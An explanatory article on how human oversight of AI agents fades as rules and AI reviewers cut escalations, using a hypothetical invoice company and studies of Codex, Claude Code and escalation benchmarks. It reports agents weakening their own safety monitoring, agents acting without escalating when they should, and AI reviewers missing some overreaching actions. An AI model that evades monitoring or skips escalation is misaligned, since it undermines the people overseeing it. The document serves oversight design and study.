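# How human oversight of AI fades as fewer cases are escalated

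## How cases reach a human reviewer, and why fewer do over time

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can watch what it does, step in, and overrule it. The European Union's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how policymakers, developers and the companies that deploy AI have converged on it as a safeguard. When a system handles a few cases a day, a person can check every one. But an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks through other software, can handle thousands. One common solution is for the agent to settle routine cases alone and pass the rest to a person, whose decisions then apply to similar cases in future.

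An *escalation* sends a case to a human reviewer to decide, instead of letting the system settle it. The *escalation rate* is the share of all cases in a given period that go to a reviewer. A *rule* is a standing instruction, approved by a person, that settles a class of cases without escalation. An *auto-resolved case* is one that a rule or the system settles without a human looking at it.

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent settles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. An invoice arrives with a freight charge that the purchase order does not mention. The agent has no rule for this, so it holds the payment and sends the invoice to a reviewer in the accounts department. The reviewer looks up the supplier's contract, sees that the charge is small and allowable, and approves it. The company then records the decision as a rule that the agent should pay freight charges below a certain amount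 where the contract allows them. When another such invoice arrives some weeks later, the agent applies the rule and pays it without human review.

Some products let a user approve a case and stop similar ones from being escalated with a single button. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before running most commands. Besides "Yes" and "No", the prompt often includes "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, choosing this option for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) saves a rule to a settings file, and the rule then applies to future sessions anywhere in the same project. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one rule allowing shell commands,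 and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Designs for business workflows have the same structure. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen ways to couple language models with rules. In one, "Division by Competence", the rules decide the cases they can and pass on any they leave unknown or in conflict. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a shared software component that routes agents' cases to the right people. They suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may be a sign that the system can safely take over those decisions. They expect human intervention to shrink gradually "as reliability improves", though it would shrink even if reliability did not improve.

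### The arithmetic of a falling rate

Suppose that every case belongs to one of a fixed set of types, that type i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases, that cases arrive independently of one another, and that each type goes to a person exactly once, after which a rule covers it. The next case then reaches a reviewer only if its type has never turned up before. The chance that the next case is of type i is pᵢ. The chance that none of the n earlier cases was of type i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Multiplying the two and adding over all types gives the chance that the next case is new:

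Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Statisticians call this quantity the expected "missing mass", the total probability of every kind that has not yet appeared in a sample. It comes up whenever someone samples from a large set of kinds, such as the species of fish in a pond or the words in a language.

The invented invoice company has 10 common types of invoice, each making up 9% of the total, and 1,000 rare types at 0.01% each, so each rare type appears about once a month. The first invoice has a 100% chance of being escalated because no rules exist yet. After a hundred invoices, which is a morning's work, nearly every common type has had its one escalation, and the chance that the next invoice is escalated is down to about 10%. The chance then falls slowly as the rare types appear for the first time.

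| Month | Invoices escalated | Escalation rate for the month | Chance that the next invoice is new, at month's end | Rules in force at month's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 642 | 6.4% | 3.7% | 642 |
| 2 | 233 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 875 |
| 3 | 86 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 960 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 992 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 1,003 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.02% | 1,008 |

In the first month, the reviewers see about thirty invoices each working day. By the sixth month, they see about one a week, and roughly 1,000 rules cover the rest. These figures are rounded expected values.

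The formula uses only the frequencies of the types and the number of cases, so its results don't depend on whether the rules are right. If the reviewer had decided each new type of invoice by tossing a coin, about half of the rules would be wrong, but every expected value in the table would be the same. The only thing that changes during these six months is how many types of invoice have already come up, and the agent does not get better at judging them.

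Escalations in the example would fall steeply with other frequencies too, as long as the number of types is limited. A very common type adds little to the chance that the next case is of a new type, because it has almost certainly appeared already, and a very rare one adds little because it hardly ever comes up. After n cases, a type adds the most when its frequency is 1/(n + 1), and even then it adds less than 1/(e·n), with e ≈ 2.718. Berend and Kontorovich (2011) use this in *The Missing Mass Problem* to show that with N types, the chance that the next case is new is at most N/(e·n), whatever the frequencies. For the company's 1,010 types, this ceiling is 3.72% after 10,000 invoices. The example is just below it, at 3.68%, because its rare types have close to the frequency that adds the most at that point. After 50,000 invoices, the ceiling is about 0.74% for any company with 1,010 types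 and the same loop.

With an unlimited supply of types, the chance still tends to zero, but Berend and Kontorovich show that for any schedule of decline, however slow, some set of type frequencies produces a slower one. Real schemes also differ from the model in other ways. A rule that covers more than the type it came from makes the rate fall faster, while a reviewer who waits for several similar cases before approving a rule slows the fall. Types that did not exist at the start, such as invoices under a new tax, keep some escalations coming as long as new types keep appearing. The exact curve in the table is therefore a poor forecast for a real company, though some decline is much harder to avoid.

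A manager who does not know the frequencies can still estimate the current rate with the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of types that have appeared exactly once by the number of cases so far. At the end of the first month, the invoice company would have about 368 such types among 10,000 invoices, which again gives 3.7%. Each of these types corresponds to a rule that no invoice has matched since the one that prompted it, so the manager can count them from an ordinary log of which rule settled which invoice.

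### When an AI reviewer stands in for the person

Rules can keep cases from reaching people, and so can an *AI reviewer*, a separate AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. OpenAI added one to Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where it can act freely. In the default setting, it had to wait for the user's approval before doing anything outside it.

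*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 crossed its boundary, and each would have interrupted the user in the manual setting. Instead, an AI reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route; after the other three, it stopped and asked the user. The share of all actions decided by people thus fell from 7.2% to 0.03%. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the use and the configuration. They estimate that, in general, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than before.

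That share is close to the invoice company's in its sixth month, but the Codex users reached it by changing one setting rather than writing rules for half a year. The snapshot doesn't show what the users would have done with the 713 approved actions. Some might have deserved a refusal, since AI reviewers do let some dangerous actions through, but the number can't be worked out from a count of escalations.

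Claude Code first checks each action against standing rules, both built-in and the user's own, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions the rules allow go ahead without further review, as do file edits inside the project. An AI classifier, "a substitute for a human approver", reviews actions that are still undecided. When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. The matter goes to a person only after three denials in a row or twenty in one session. If the agent is running in the background with no screen to show a question on, the program ends instead. In August 2026 Anthropic made this arrangement the default for new sessions on most of its plans for individuals and teams.

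### Too many cases and too few

Both companies introduced AI reviewers to address a different problem, *approval fatigue*, in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic found in an early count that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in a later one 97%. These rates are weak evidence of fatigue on their own, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Stronger evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

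In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The low blocking rates may not carry over to ordinary work, because the testers had no projects at stake and Anthropic published the result in support of its own product. The drop within a session is consistent with people paying less attention as they review more prompts.

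When the same problem affects a whole organisation, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call it "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Agents act faster than people can review, and repeated requests erode scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. Their remedies include limiting each reviewer's workload, adding reviewers, pausing low-priority agents, and automatically handling low-risk, easily reversed actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds that approving every action is "already showing strain" and notes that several sources favour graduated autonomy, in which the form of oversight depends on the task's length and stakes.

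These are sensible answers to fatigue, but several of them work by sending people fewer cases. The invoice company's reviewers in month six aren't fatigued. They could spend an hour on every escalated invoice, but they see only four a month and have almost no contact with the other 9,996. Cutting escalations relieves fatigue but would reduce that contact further, so a manager who confuses the two problems will choose the wrong remedy. Mitchell and colleagues describe both in the same paper, with some users clicking through prompt after prompt and others losing the ability to engage with a system because it seldom requires their input. Reid and colleagues balance their advice on triage with a recommendation to reserve a proportion of decisions for people, so that they stay engaged and skilled.

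### What a company may lose

The most immediate loss is information about errors. Suppose that 50 of the company's 1,000 rules for rare invoices are wrong. Each of those types appears about once a month, so the agent settles about 50 invoices wrongly every month. None of them is among the four that reach a reviewer, because the loop escalates only invoices that no rule covers. A wrong rule for one of the common types would lead the agent to misjudge 900 invoices a month, and no reviewer would see those either. Some suppliers will complain if the company underpays them, but fewer will report an overpayment.

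Reviewers may also lose their skill through lack of practice, since someone who used to settle thirty unusual invoices a day now gets one a week. The company also has fewer occasions to reconsider its rules. A person gives a rule full attention when approving it, but nothing in the process prompts another review, even if prices or contracts change and the rule goes out of date. A reviewer who sees four invoices a month has little chance of noticing that an earlier decision was a mistake. In the first month, the reviewer might have noticed because hundreds of unusual invoices came in, and many resembled ones already decided.

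A low escalation rate does not make any of these losses certain. For instance, a company that regularly audits paid invoices still learns about its errors. But it has to arrange these audits separately, whereas the early escalations revealed some errors as a by-product.

The worry is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants, power stations and flight decks where automatic controllers did the routine work while a human operator monitored them and took over in emergencies. Bainbridge observed that designers of such systems tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. The operator is left with the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little thought given to supporting the person who does them.

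Those leftover tasks are also the hard ones, and automation deprives operators of the practice they need to stay good at them. Manual skill deteriorates without use. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Monitoring does not make up for the lost practice, because even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the operator sees no trend until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful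 automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument directly to AI agents, as does *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article. It argues that oversight "quietly depreciates, task by task" as the system takes over the practice that the overseer's judgement depends on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is more cautious, calling the application to software agents "analogical rather than measured".

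The caution seems right, because some of the 1983 argument does not apply to an accounts department. Bainbridge's operators had minutes or seconds to act and had to keep the plant's current state in mind, and Bainbridge concludes that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. An invoice can usually wait while the reviewer looks things up. The points that knowledge fades without use and grows only through feedback do not depend on speed and apply to both settings. The loss of occasions to reconsider the rules has no close counterpart in the paper, because designers specified the automatic control in Bainbridge's plants, whereas the invoice company's reviewers approve its rules themselves, one case at a time.

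## Turning a reviewer's decision into a rule

When a reviewer at the invoice company approves a freight charge on one invoice, the resulting rule applies that decision to future invoices. Someone has to choose which invoices the rule covers, and a bad choice is hard to notice later because reviewers no longer see the invoices it settles.

### What to write down

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for work in which a person approves an action that is hard to undo, such as publishing a translation or merging new code into a product. It criticizes ordinary logs because an entry like "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice was looking at or which policy applied. In the proposed design, the record of an approval includes a fixed copy of the evidence, the reviewer's identity and authority, the version of the policy in force, and the time. Just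 before the action is carried out, separate software compares the action with the record and blocks it if the two don't match. For example, if someone edits the translation after the approval, the approval no longer counts.

A rule that lets cases skip the reviewer needs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues require it to state which cases it covers, which checks each case must pass, which failures those checks cannot detect, and how to reverse it. For the freight charge, the record might look like this:

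| What to record | Entry for the freight rule |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence the reviewer saw | An invoice with an $85 freight charge, a purchase order without one, and a contract clause allowing freight at cost |
| Cases covered | Freight charges of up to $150 from any supplier whose current contract allows them |
| Checks that must pass | The contract is in force and has a freight clause; the charge is $150 or less; the company has not already paid freight for the same delivery |
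| Failures the checks cannot detect | The supplier charges more than the carrier did |
| Withdrawal | The accounts manager switches the rule off, freight charges go to a reviewer again, and the company reclaims any overpayments |
| Owner | The name of the person who approved the rule, and the date |

The entry on undetectable failures is the easiest to leave out. The contract allows freight *at cost*, but the checks only compare the charge with a ceiling, so a supplier who pays a carrier $40 and bills $140 will pass every time. The company may decide that such sums aren't worth chasing, but the entry means that someone has made that decision and that an auditor knows where to look.

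*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also calls for a named owner and warns that a review gate whose exceptions leave no lasting record "becomes optional whenever pressure rises". The record could include an expiry date, after which the rule stops applying unless someone approves it again.

Withdrawing a rule may not stop what it allowed. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a system of access permissions for AI agents, notes that permissions can overlap, so removing one may leave the same access in place under another. The invoice company could switch off its freight rule, but a different rule that pays any invoice within $200 of the purchase order could still let the same charges through. One test is to rerun some invoices that the old rule settled and confirm that they now go to a reviewer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems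 and five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents let users change their policies over time, while the proposals largely overlooked this option.

A company can also test a draft rule before anyone approves it. *AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Google Cloud whose working example processes invoices. An expert explains in ordinary language what the agent got wrong, and a language model drafts a rule to correct it. Software then checks that the draft matches the invoice that prompted it and runs it on a sample of past cases. If the draft catches cases it shouldn't, the model narrows it, perhaps to one vendor or a range of amounts. After three failed attempts, the expert sees a warning. The software checks for conflicts with existing rules and saves nothing without the expert's approval. A saved rule includes the approver's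 name, the date and the cases that prompted it, and a switch turns it off without deleting its history.

Such a test can show that a draft rule is too broad for the invoices the company already has, but it can show little about kinds of invoices that have never arrived. A supplier who has always inflated freight charges will also look normal in the sample. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues offer a working implementation but report no measurements of how well the resulting rules perform.

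### Exact matches and wider rules

The most cautious option is to reuse a decision only when a new case matches the old one. For Bindschaedler and colleagues, the same version of the policy must be in force, the two cases must be identical once software has removed differences that don't matter, and the original reviewer must still have sufficient authority. Each reuse creates a record that points back to the original decision. If any condition fails, the case goes to a person.

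Someone still has to choose which differences don't matter. No two invoices are identical, since each has its own number and date. If the company ignores just those two details, it can reuse the freight decision only when the same supplier charges the same $85 under the same contract, which won't save much work. If it also ignores the amount, a $900 charge counts as a match. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a match safe only if it compares everything relevant to the decision, or if another check covers what it leaves out.

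A wider rule saves more work because it also settles cases that differ from the original in ways that could matter. The reviewer saw an $85 charge from one supplier. Raising the ceiling to $150 and extending the rule to other suppliers are two further decisions that the original invoice doesn't support. The reviewer may have good reasons for both, such as knowing what carriers usually charge, and those reasons belong in the record too.

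In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a danger in letting an agent work out for itself which new cases resemble old ones, instead of giving it a written rule. They gave small AI models a queue of ten requests, for instance to delete old files. The seventh file was under a legal hold, which means nobody may delete it. The third file was an ordinary one in one version of the queue. In the other version, the legal department had lifted an earlier hold on it, so deleting it was correct.

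With the lifted hold earlier in the queue, all 13 models acted on the forbidden item more often. The worst affected model did so in 813 of 1,536 runs, against 84 when the third item was an ordinary one. The least affected went from none to four, which could be chance. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status next to it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested this way. These were small models, mostly running without step-by-step reasoning, so the effect may differ in size in the agents a large company would use. But the remedy takes little work. A rule that makes the agent look up the freight clause in each supplier's contract is safer than a past approval the agent can imitate.

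### A replay of 271,035 decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated how much reviewing these methods would save by replaying 271,035 recorded cases from three public datasets: 33,056 reviews of code changes written by AI agents, 236,532 machine-translated passages that people checked before publication, and 1,447 decisions by writers about AI suggestions. They counted a review as avoided if an earlier decision or a rule would have settled the case without a person. They then compared each automatic outcome with the person's actual decision and counted any difference as a disagreement.

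| Dataset and method | Reviews avoided | Disagreements as a share of all cases | Disagreements as a share of avoided reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes, exact reuse | 0.9% | 0.04% | about 4% |
| Code changes, exact reuse and a rule | 8.5% | 0.1% | about 1% |
| Translation, exact reuse | 16.8% | 5.3% | about 32% |
| Translation, exact reuse and a rule | 25.0% | 10.6% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions, exact reuse | 72.0% | 27.6% | about 38% |

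Exact reuse hardly ever applied to code, because two changes are rarely the same. Most of the saving came from a rule that let a change through if it touched only documentation and passed automatic checks. Changes to passwords and logins, encryption or deployment scripts were not eligible.

The translation rule did much worse. It skipped review for short passages from subject areas considered low-risk, provided that they passed checks on terminology and structure. Adding it raised the share of avoided reviews from 16.79% to 25.00%, a gain of 8.21 percentage points. It also raised disagreements by 5.20 percentage points. Both figures are shares of the same 236,532 cases, so dividing one by the other gives the share of the newly avoided reviews that ended in disagreement:

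5.20 / 8.21 ≈ 63%

The rule avoided about 19,400 more reviews, and in about 12,300 of them (63%) the person had decided differently. The 42% in the table is lower because it averages the rule with exact reuse. A manager who saw only that average would underestimate how badly the rule was doing. Bindschaedler and colleagues could separate the two because they had records of what settled each case.

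A disagreement is not necessarily an error. Reviewers in the translation dataset could approve a passage or edit it, and any edit to a passage that the rule would have published unchanged counted as a disagreement. Some edits fix a mistranslation, while others replace an acceptable phrase with one the reviewer prefers. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a keyword search to classify all 25,004 disagreements among the avoided translation reviews. The search labelled 1,768 as smoothing clumsy text, 1,531 as moving phrases and 145 as changing terminology. The other 86% were unclassified, and nobody checked the labels by hand, so the share of real errors is unknown.

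High agreement can also mislead. If reviewers approve nearly every documentation change without reading it closely, a rule that approves them all will agree with the reviewers nearly every time. The 1% disagreement rate for code shows that the rule imitates past reviewers well, which is reassuring only to the extent that they reviewed carefully. The rate also doesn't reflect how much each disagreement matters. A code change is usually easy to reverse, but readers may see a published translation before anyone corrects it.

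Exact reuse also calls for caution, because about a third of the reused decisions in translation, and a larger share in writing, differed from what the person went on to decide. Translation cases were matched on the original passage and language pair but not the machine's draft, and writing cases on the preceding text and prompt template but not the suggestion. A person could have approved one draft and edited another that counted as the same case. People also vary in taste, and the replay can't show how much of the disagreement came from that. The datasets didn't record whether past reviewers still had the authority to decide, so the replay treated them as if they did.

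### How wide people make their own rules

Researchers chose the rules in the replay, but users often choose much broader ones. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command beginning with the name of a general-purpose tool such as Python. Because Python can run any program the agent writes, Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. If the 5% and 43% are both shares of all active users, as seems likely, then nearly everyone with a rule allowing shell commands had one this broad.

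Other users did not use rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

People without a software background showed the opposite tendency in an experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants approved or denied every action themselves. Others saw only the actions that an AI model had not already allowed. The remaining 35 each wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information.

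Of the resulting 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", which leaves the decision for later. The other 26 settled the decision in advance, with 10 set to "allow" and 16 to "never".

The people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the seven unwanted actions than those who decided everything case by case, by about 20 percentage points. Their "allow" rules were not the main reason, because only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically. Participants approved the other 133 at the time. When an "ask" rule returned an unwanted action to them, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among participants who saw every action. The experiment doesn't show why. Having written rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan did not test this.

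The four categories were very broad. A single rule on spending had to cover both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass the user didn't, so "ask" was a sensible choice. Breadth only partly explains the result, though, because 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, where every action was unwanted and "never" would have had no downside. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, because they had judged only two examples in each category and hadn't seen the actions that would come up that day. The participants also had no real money or data at stake. Some of the rule writers joined after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

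A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" is making a rule in the middle of a task and wants the interruptions to stop. Yan's participants weren't interrupting other work to write their rules, but they had only a few invented examples to go on. An accounts reviewer who has just decided an invoice is in a better position than either group to write a rule, because the reviewer has a real case to work from. But the reviewer may be as impatient as the programmer, especially in the first month, when about thirty cases arrive each day.

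Giving users better choices on the approval screen may help. Yan suggests that the software could detect repeated approvals, such as messages to the same recipient, and offer a rule for that recipient alone. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a similar system, ConLeash. When an agent wants to search for a file, the user can allow searches within one folder only, and gets a new prompt if the agent later tries another. In the team's own test, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded what the user had allowed. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket ones in the comparison system.

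The invoice company could offer its reviewers the options "this supplier only" and "all suppliers with a freight clause", and show beside each one how many of last month's invoices it would have settled.

### Whether approving every rule approves the whole

Because rules can interact, people can approve every rule without foreseeing every outcome. By the sixth month at the invoice company, people have approved each of the thousand or so rules that settle all the routine invoices. A manager might argue that they have in effect approved every outcome, so human oversight is complete. This would be a fair conclusion if each rule worked independently of the others and its approver had understood every case it covers.

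Suppose a supplier emails the company to say it has changed banks. A reviewer confirms the change by phone and approves a rule telling the agent to accept new bank details if the request comes from the supplier's usual email address. The reviewer is comfortable with this because a colleague still looks at the supplier's invoices and would ask about an unfamiliar account. Months later, another reviewer approves a rule telling the agent to pay invoices under $5,000 from any supplier with two years of undisputed bills. This also seems reasonable, since the money goes to accounts the company has paid many times.

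Then a thief breaks into a supplier's email, sends new bank details, and follows up with an invoice for $4,800. The agent accepts the details under one rule and pays the invoice under the other. Neither reviewer would have approved this payment, but each was relying on a safeguard that the other's rule removed.

An automatic check for conflicts could easily miss the problem. The software that Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues describe looks for rules with overlapping scope, but one of these rules applies to changes of bank details and the other to invoices. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in agents that use several tools. An agent with separate permissions to read files and to send email can email private files to a stranger. Their software follows sensitive data from one step to the next and lets users set prohibitions that no permission can override. The invoice company could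 forbid automatic payments to any bank account that changed in the past 60 days. That would have stopped the thief for two months, but someone has to foresee the danger to write such a rule in time.

Even one rule can produce a result its author never accepted. A reviewer who lets the agent pay bills under $500 without a purchase order probably has an occasional small purchase in mind, not forty such bills from the same supplier in one month.

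The company should also have a person approve the rule set as a whole. Reading through the list would not be enough, because the approver also needs to check how the rules work together. A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs, which would take one person about four working years to check at a minute per pair. A more practical approach is to run the full set on a month of past invoices, along with some invented frauds, and examine the resulting payments. The approver can look at the total for each supplier and at payments that depended on more than one rule.

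Such an approval covers only one version of the rule set. The company adds 642 rules in its first month, so an approval would be out of date within hours. In the sixth month it adds about four, so the approver could repeat the test after each one. If every payment record includes the version number of the rule set, as in the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor can check whether anyone had approved the combination of rules in force that day. The approval can still become outdated when prices or contracts change. But unlike a thousand separate approvals, it gives the manager a basis for saying that a person approved the whole set.

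### Who may change a rule

An agent should have no means of changing the rules that limit it, because it may find permission where nobody meant to give any. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI found in October that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Denying an agent access to the rules is safer than telling it to leave them alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the password or key for the final action only to the software that checks the approval record. They note that coding agents often have access to the user's own credentials, so such an agent could bypass the check. At the invoice company, the agent could draft rules and prepare payments but not save a rule or log in to the bank.

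The company also has to divide authority among its staff. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues let subject experts approve rules that correct particular kinds of case, but require several administrators to agree before anyone changes the core rules or the agent itself. For some rules, they recommend a second approval from a senior manager. The "don't ask again" button instead lets one person decide the case and make the rule with the same click.

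The software's maker may also affect which rules apply. Claude Code's auto mode ignores any user rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, then applies it again when the user switches to another mode. This is a sensible precaution, but a company that relies on a vendor's agent should know which of its own rules the product will ignore.

It makes sense for rules that release payments to be easier to tighten than to loosen. Any reviewer could narrow such a rule or switch it off immediately, since the harm is usually limited to a few more escalations and some late payments. Adding or widening one would need approval from a second person who did not decide the original case. With thirty new rules a day in the first month, that person would soon be approving them without thinking. The company could therefore require the second approval only for rules that would have released payment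 on many of last month's invoices, or on a few very large ones.

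## Telling whether a falling escalation rate is good news

The invoice company's escalation rate falls whether or not its rules are right, so the fall alone is no evidence that the agent is doing well. At a real company, several other things can lower the rate, sometimes at the same time. Most leave traces a manager can look for.

### What can lower the rate

The best reason for a falling escalation rate is that the system makes fewer errors and so needs less help. If this is the reason, a measure of quality that doesn't depend on escalations should improve over the same period. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among the company's own staff, human interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session from August to December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are better evidence of fewer errors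 than the fall in interventions alone, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

Broader rules are visible in the log of which rule settled which case. If a reviewer raises the ceiling on the freight rule from $150 to $1,000, that rule settles far more invoices and escalations about freight nearly stop. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", much as many Claude Code users do.

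Switching on an AI reviewer usually causes a sudden drop in escalations to people. The cases remain in the log, but a model has decided them instead of a person, so the log has to record who or what approved each one. The drop doesn't mean the cases have become safer. In OpenAI's tests on invented cases where the agent went too far, for instance by weakening security settings, the AI reviewer blocked 90.3% and let the rest through.

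The mix of cases can also change. Suppose the company escalates 200 of its 10,000 invoices one month and then takes over a chain of shops, which brings in 10,000 routine rent invoices. It still escalates 200, so the overall rate halves from 2% to 1%, even though the rate for each type of invoice stays the same.

Staff may also avoid escalating. A clerk who doubts a payment can send it to a reviewer, but has a reason not to if their manager counts invoices per hour. One principle for human oversight in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding a system should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, similarly includes in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that operators should be able to halt a whole system without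 risk of reprisal. If staff are holding back, escalations by people will fall while the agent's own do not, perhaps just after a new target is set or in only one team.

Sometimes the escalation rate falls because people have changed how they supervise. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. A company that counts only approvals would miss the interruptions.

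### Agents that do not ask

Overconfidence is harder to spot. In the simple version of the invoice example, the agent escalates whatever no rule covers, but many agents judge for themselves whether a case is clear enough to settle. If an agent wrongly judges a case to be clear, the case looks like an easy one in the log.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models make this choice. The models predicted human decisions in five tasks: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom people would say a self-driving car should save in a crash. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Most trials included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders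 had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The study compared cases with different hints to estimate how likely a prediction had to be right before a model preferred to act.

The best switching point depends on costs. Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, c_w the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c_ℓ the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average, so escalating is cheaper when

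p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

On the crash dilemmas, which have no agreed answer, the models mostly escalated. On the other four tasks, the chance of being right at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%. A value above 100% means that the fitted line never fell to one half, even for a prediction certain to be right. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at 53%, and its smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. Under the penalties above, GPT-5-mini would act on many predictions that needed review, and GPT-5-nano would escalate many that didn't. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its switching point.

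DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without a hint. The estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. A manager who saw only a model's average could miss large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

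Instructions helped some models. When GPT-5-mini was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and was given more room to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. Further training made another model almost perfect, but only while it had hints about how predictable each case was. Invoices don't come with such hints. The tasks were also simple two-way choices, and newer models have overtaken the eight tested, so the exact thresholds matter less than how widely they differed. A company that changes models may see its escalation rate fall even though its rules and invoices are the same and the agent is no more accurate.

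Agents that work through longer tasks also fail to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five essential details in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agents could ask a simulated person questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps by asking, while GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 86% of these tasks when it had all the information, but only 5% when it had to ask for what was missing. Judged by its escalation rate, GPT-5.3-Codex would have looked like the more independent of the two.

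A manager can't learn how an agent will behave by asking it. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had ten models judge whether a proposed action needed the user's approval, then carry out the same tasks with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when doing the work, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company could therefore keep a set of unclear past invoices and have each new version of the agent process them in a test system. If the new version escalates far fewer of them than the old one, someone should check how it settled the rest.

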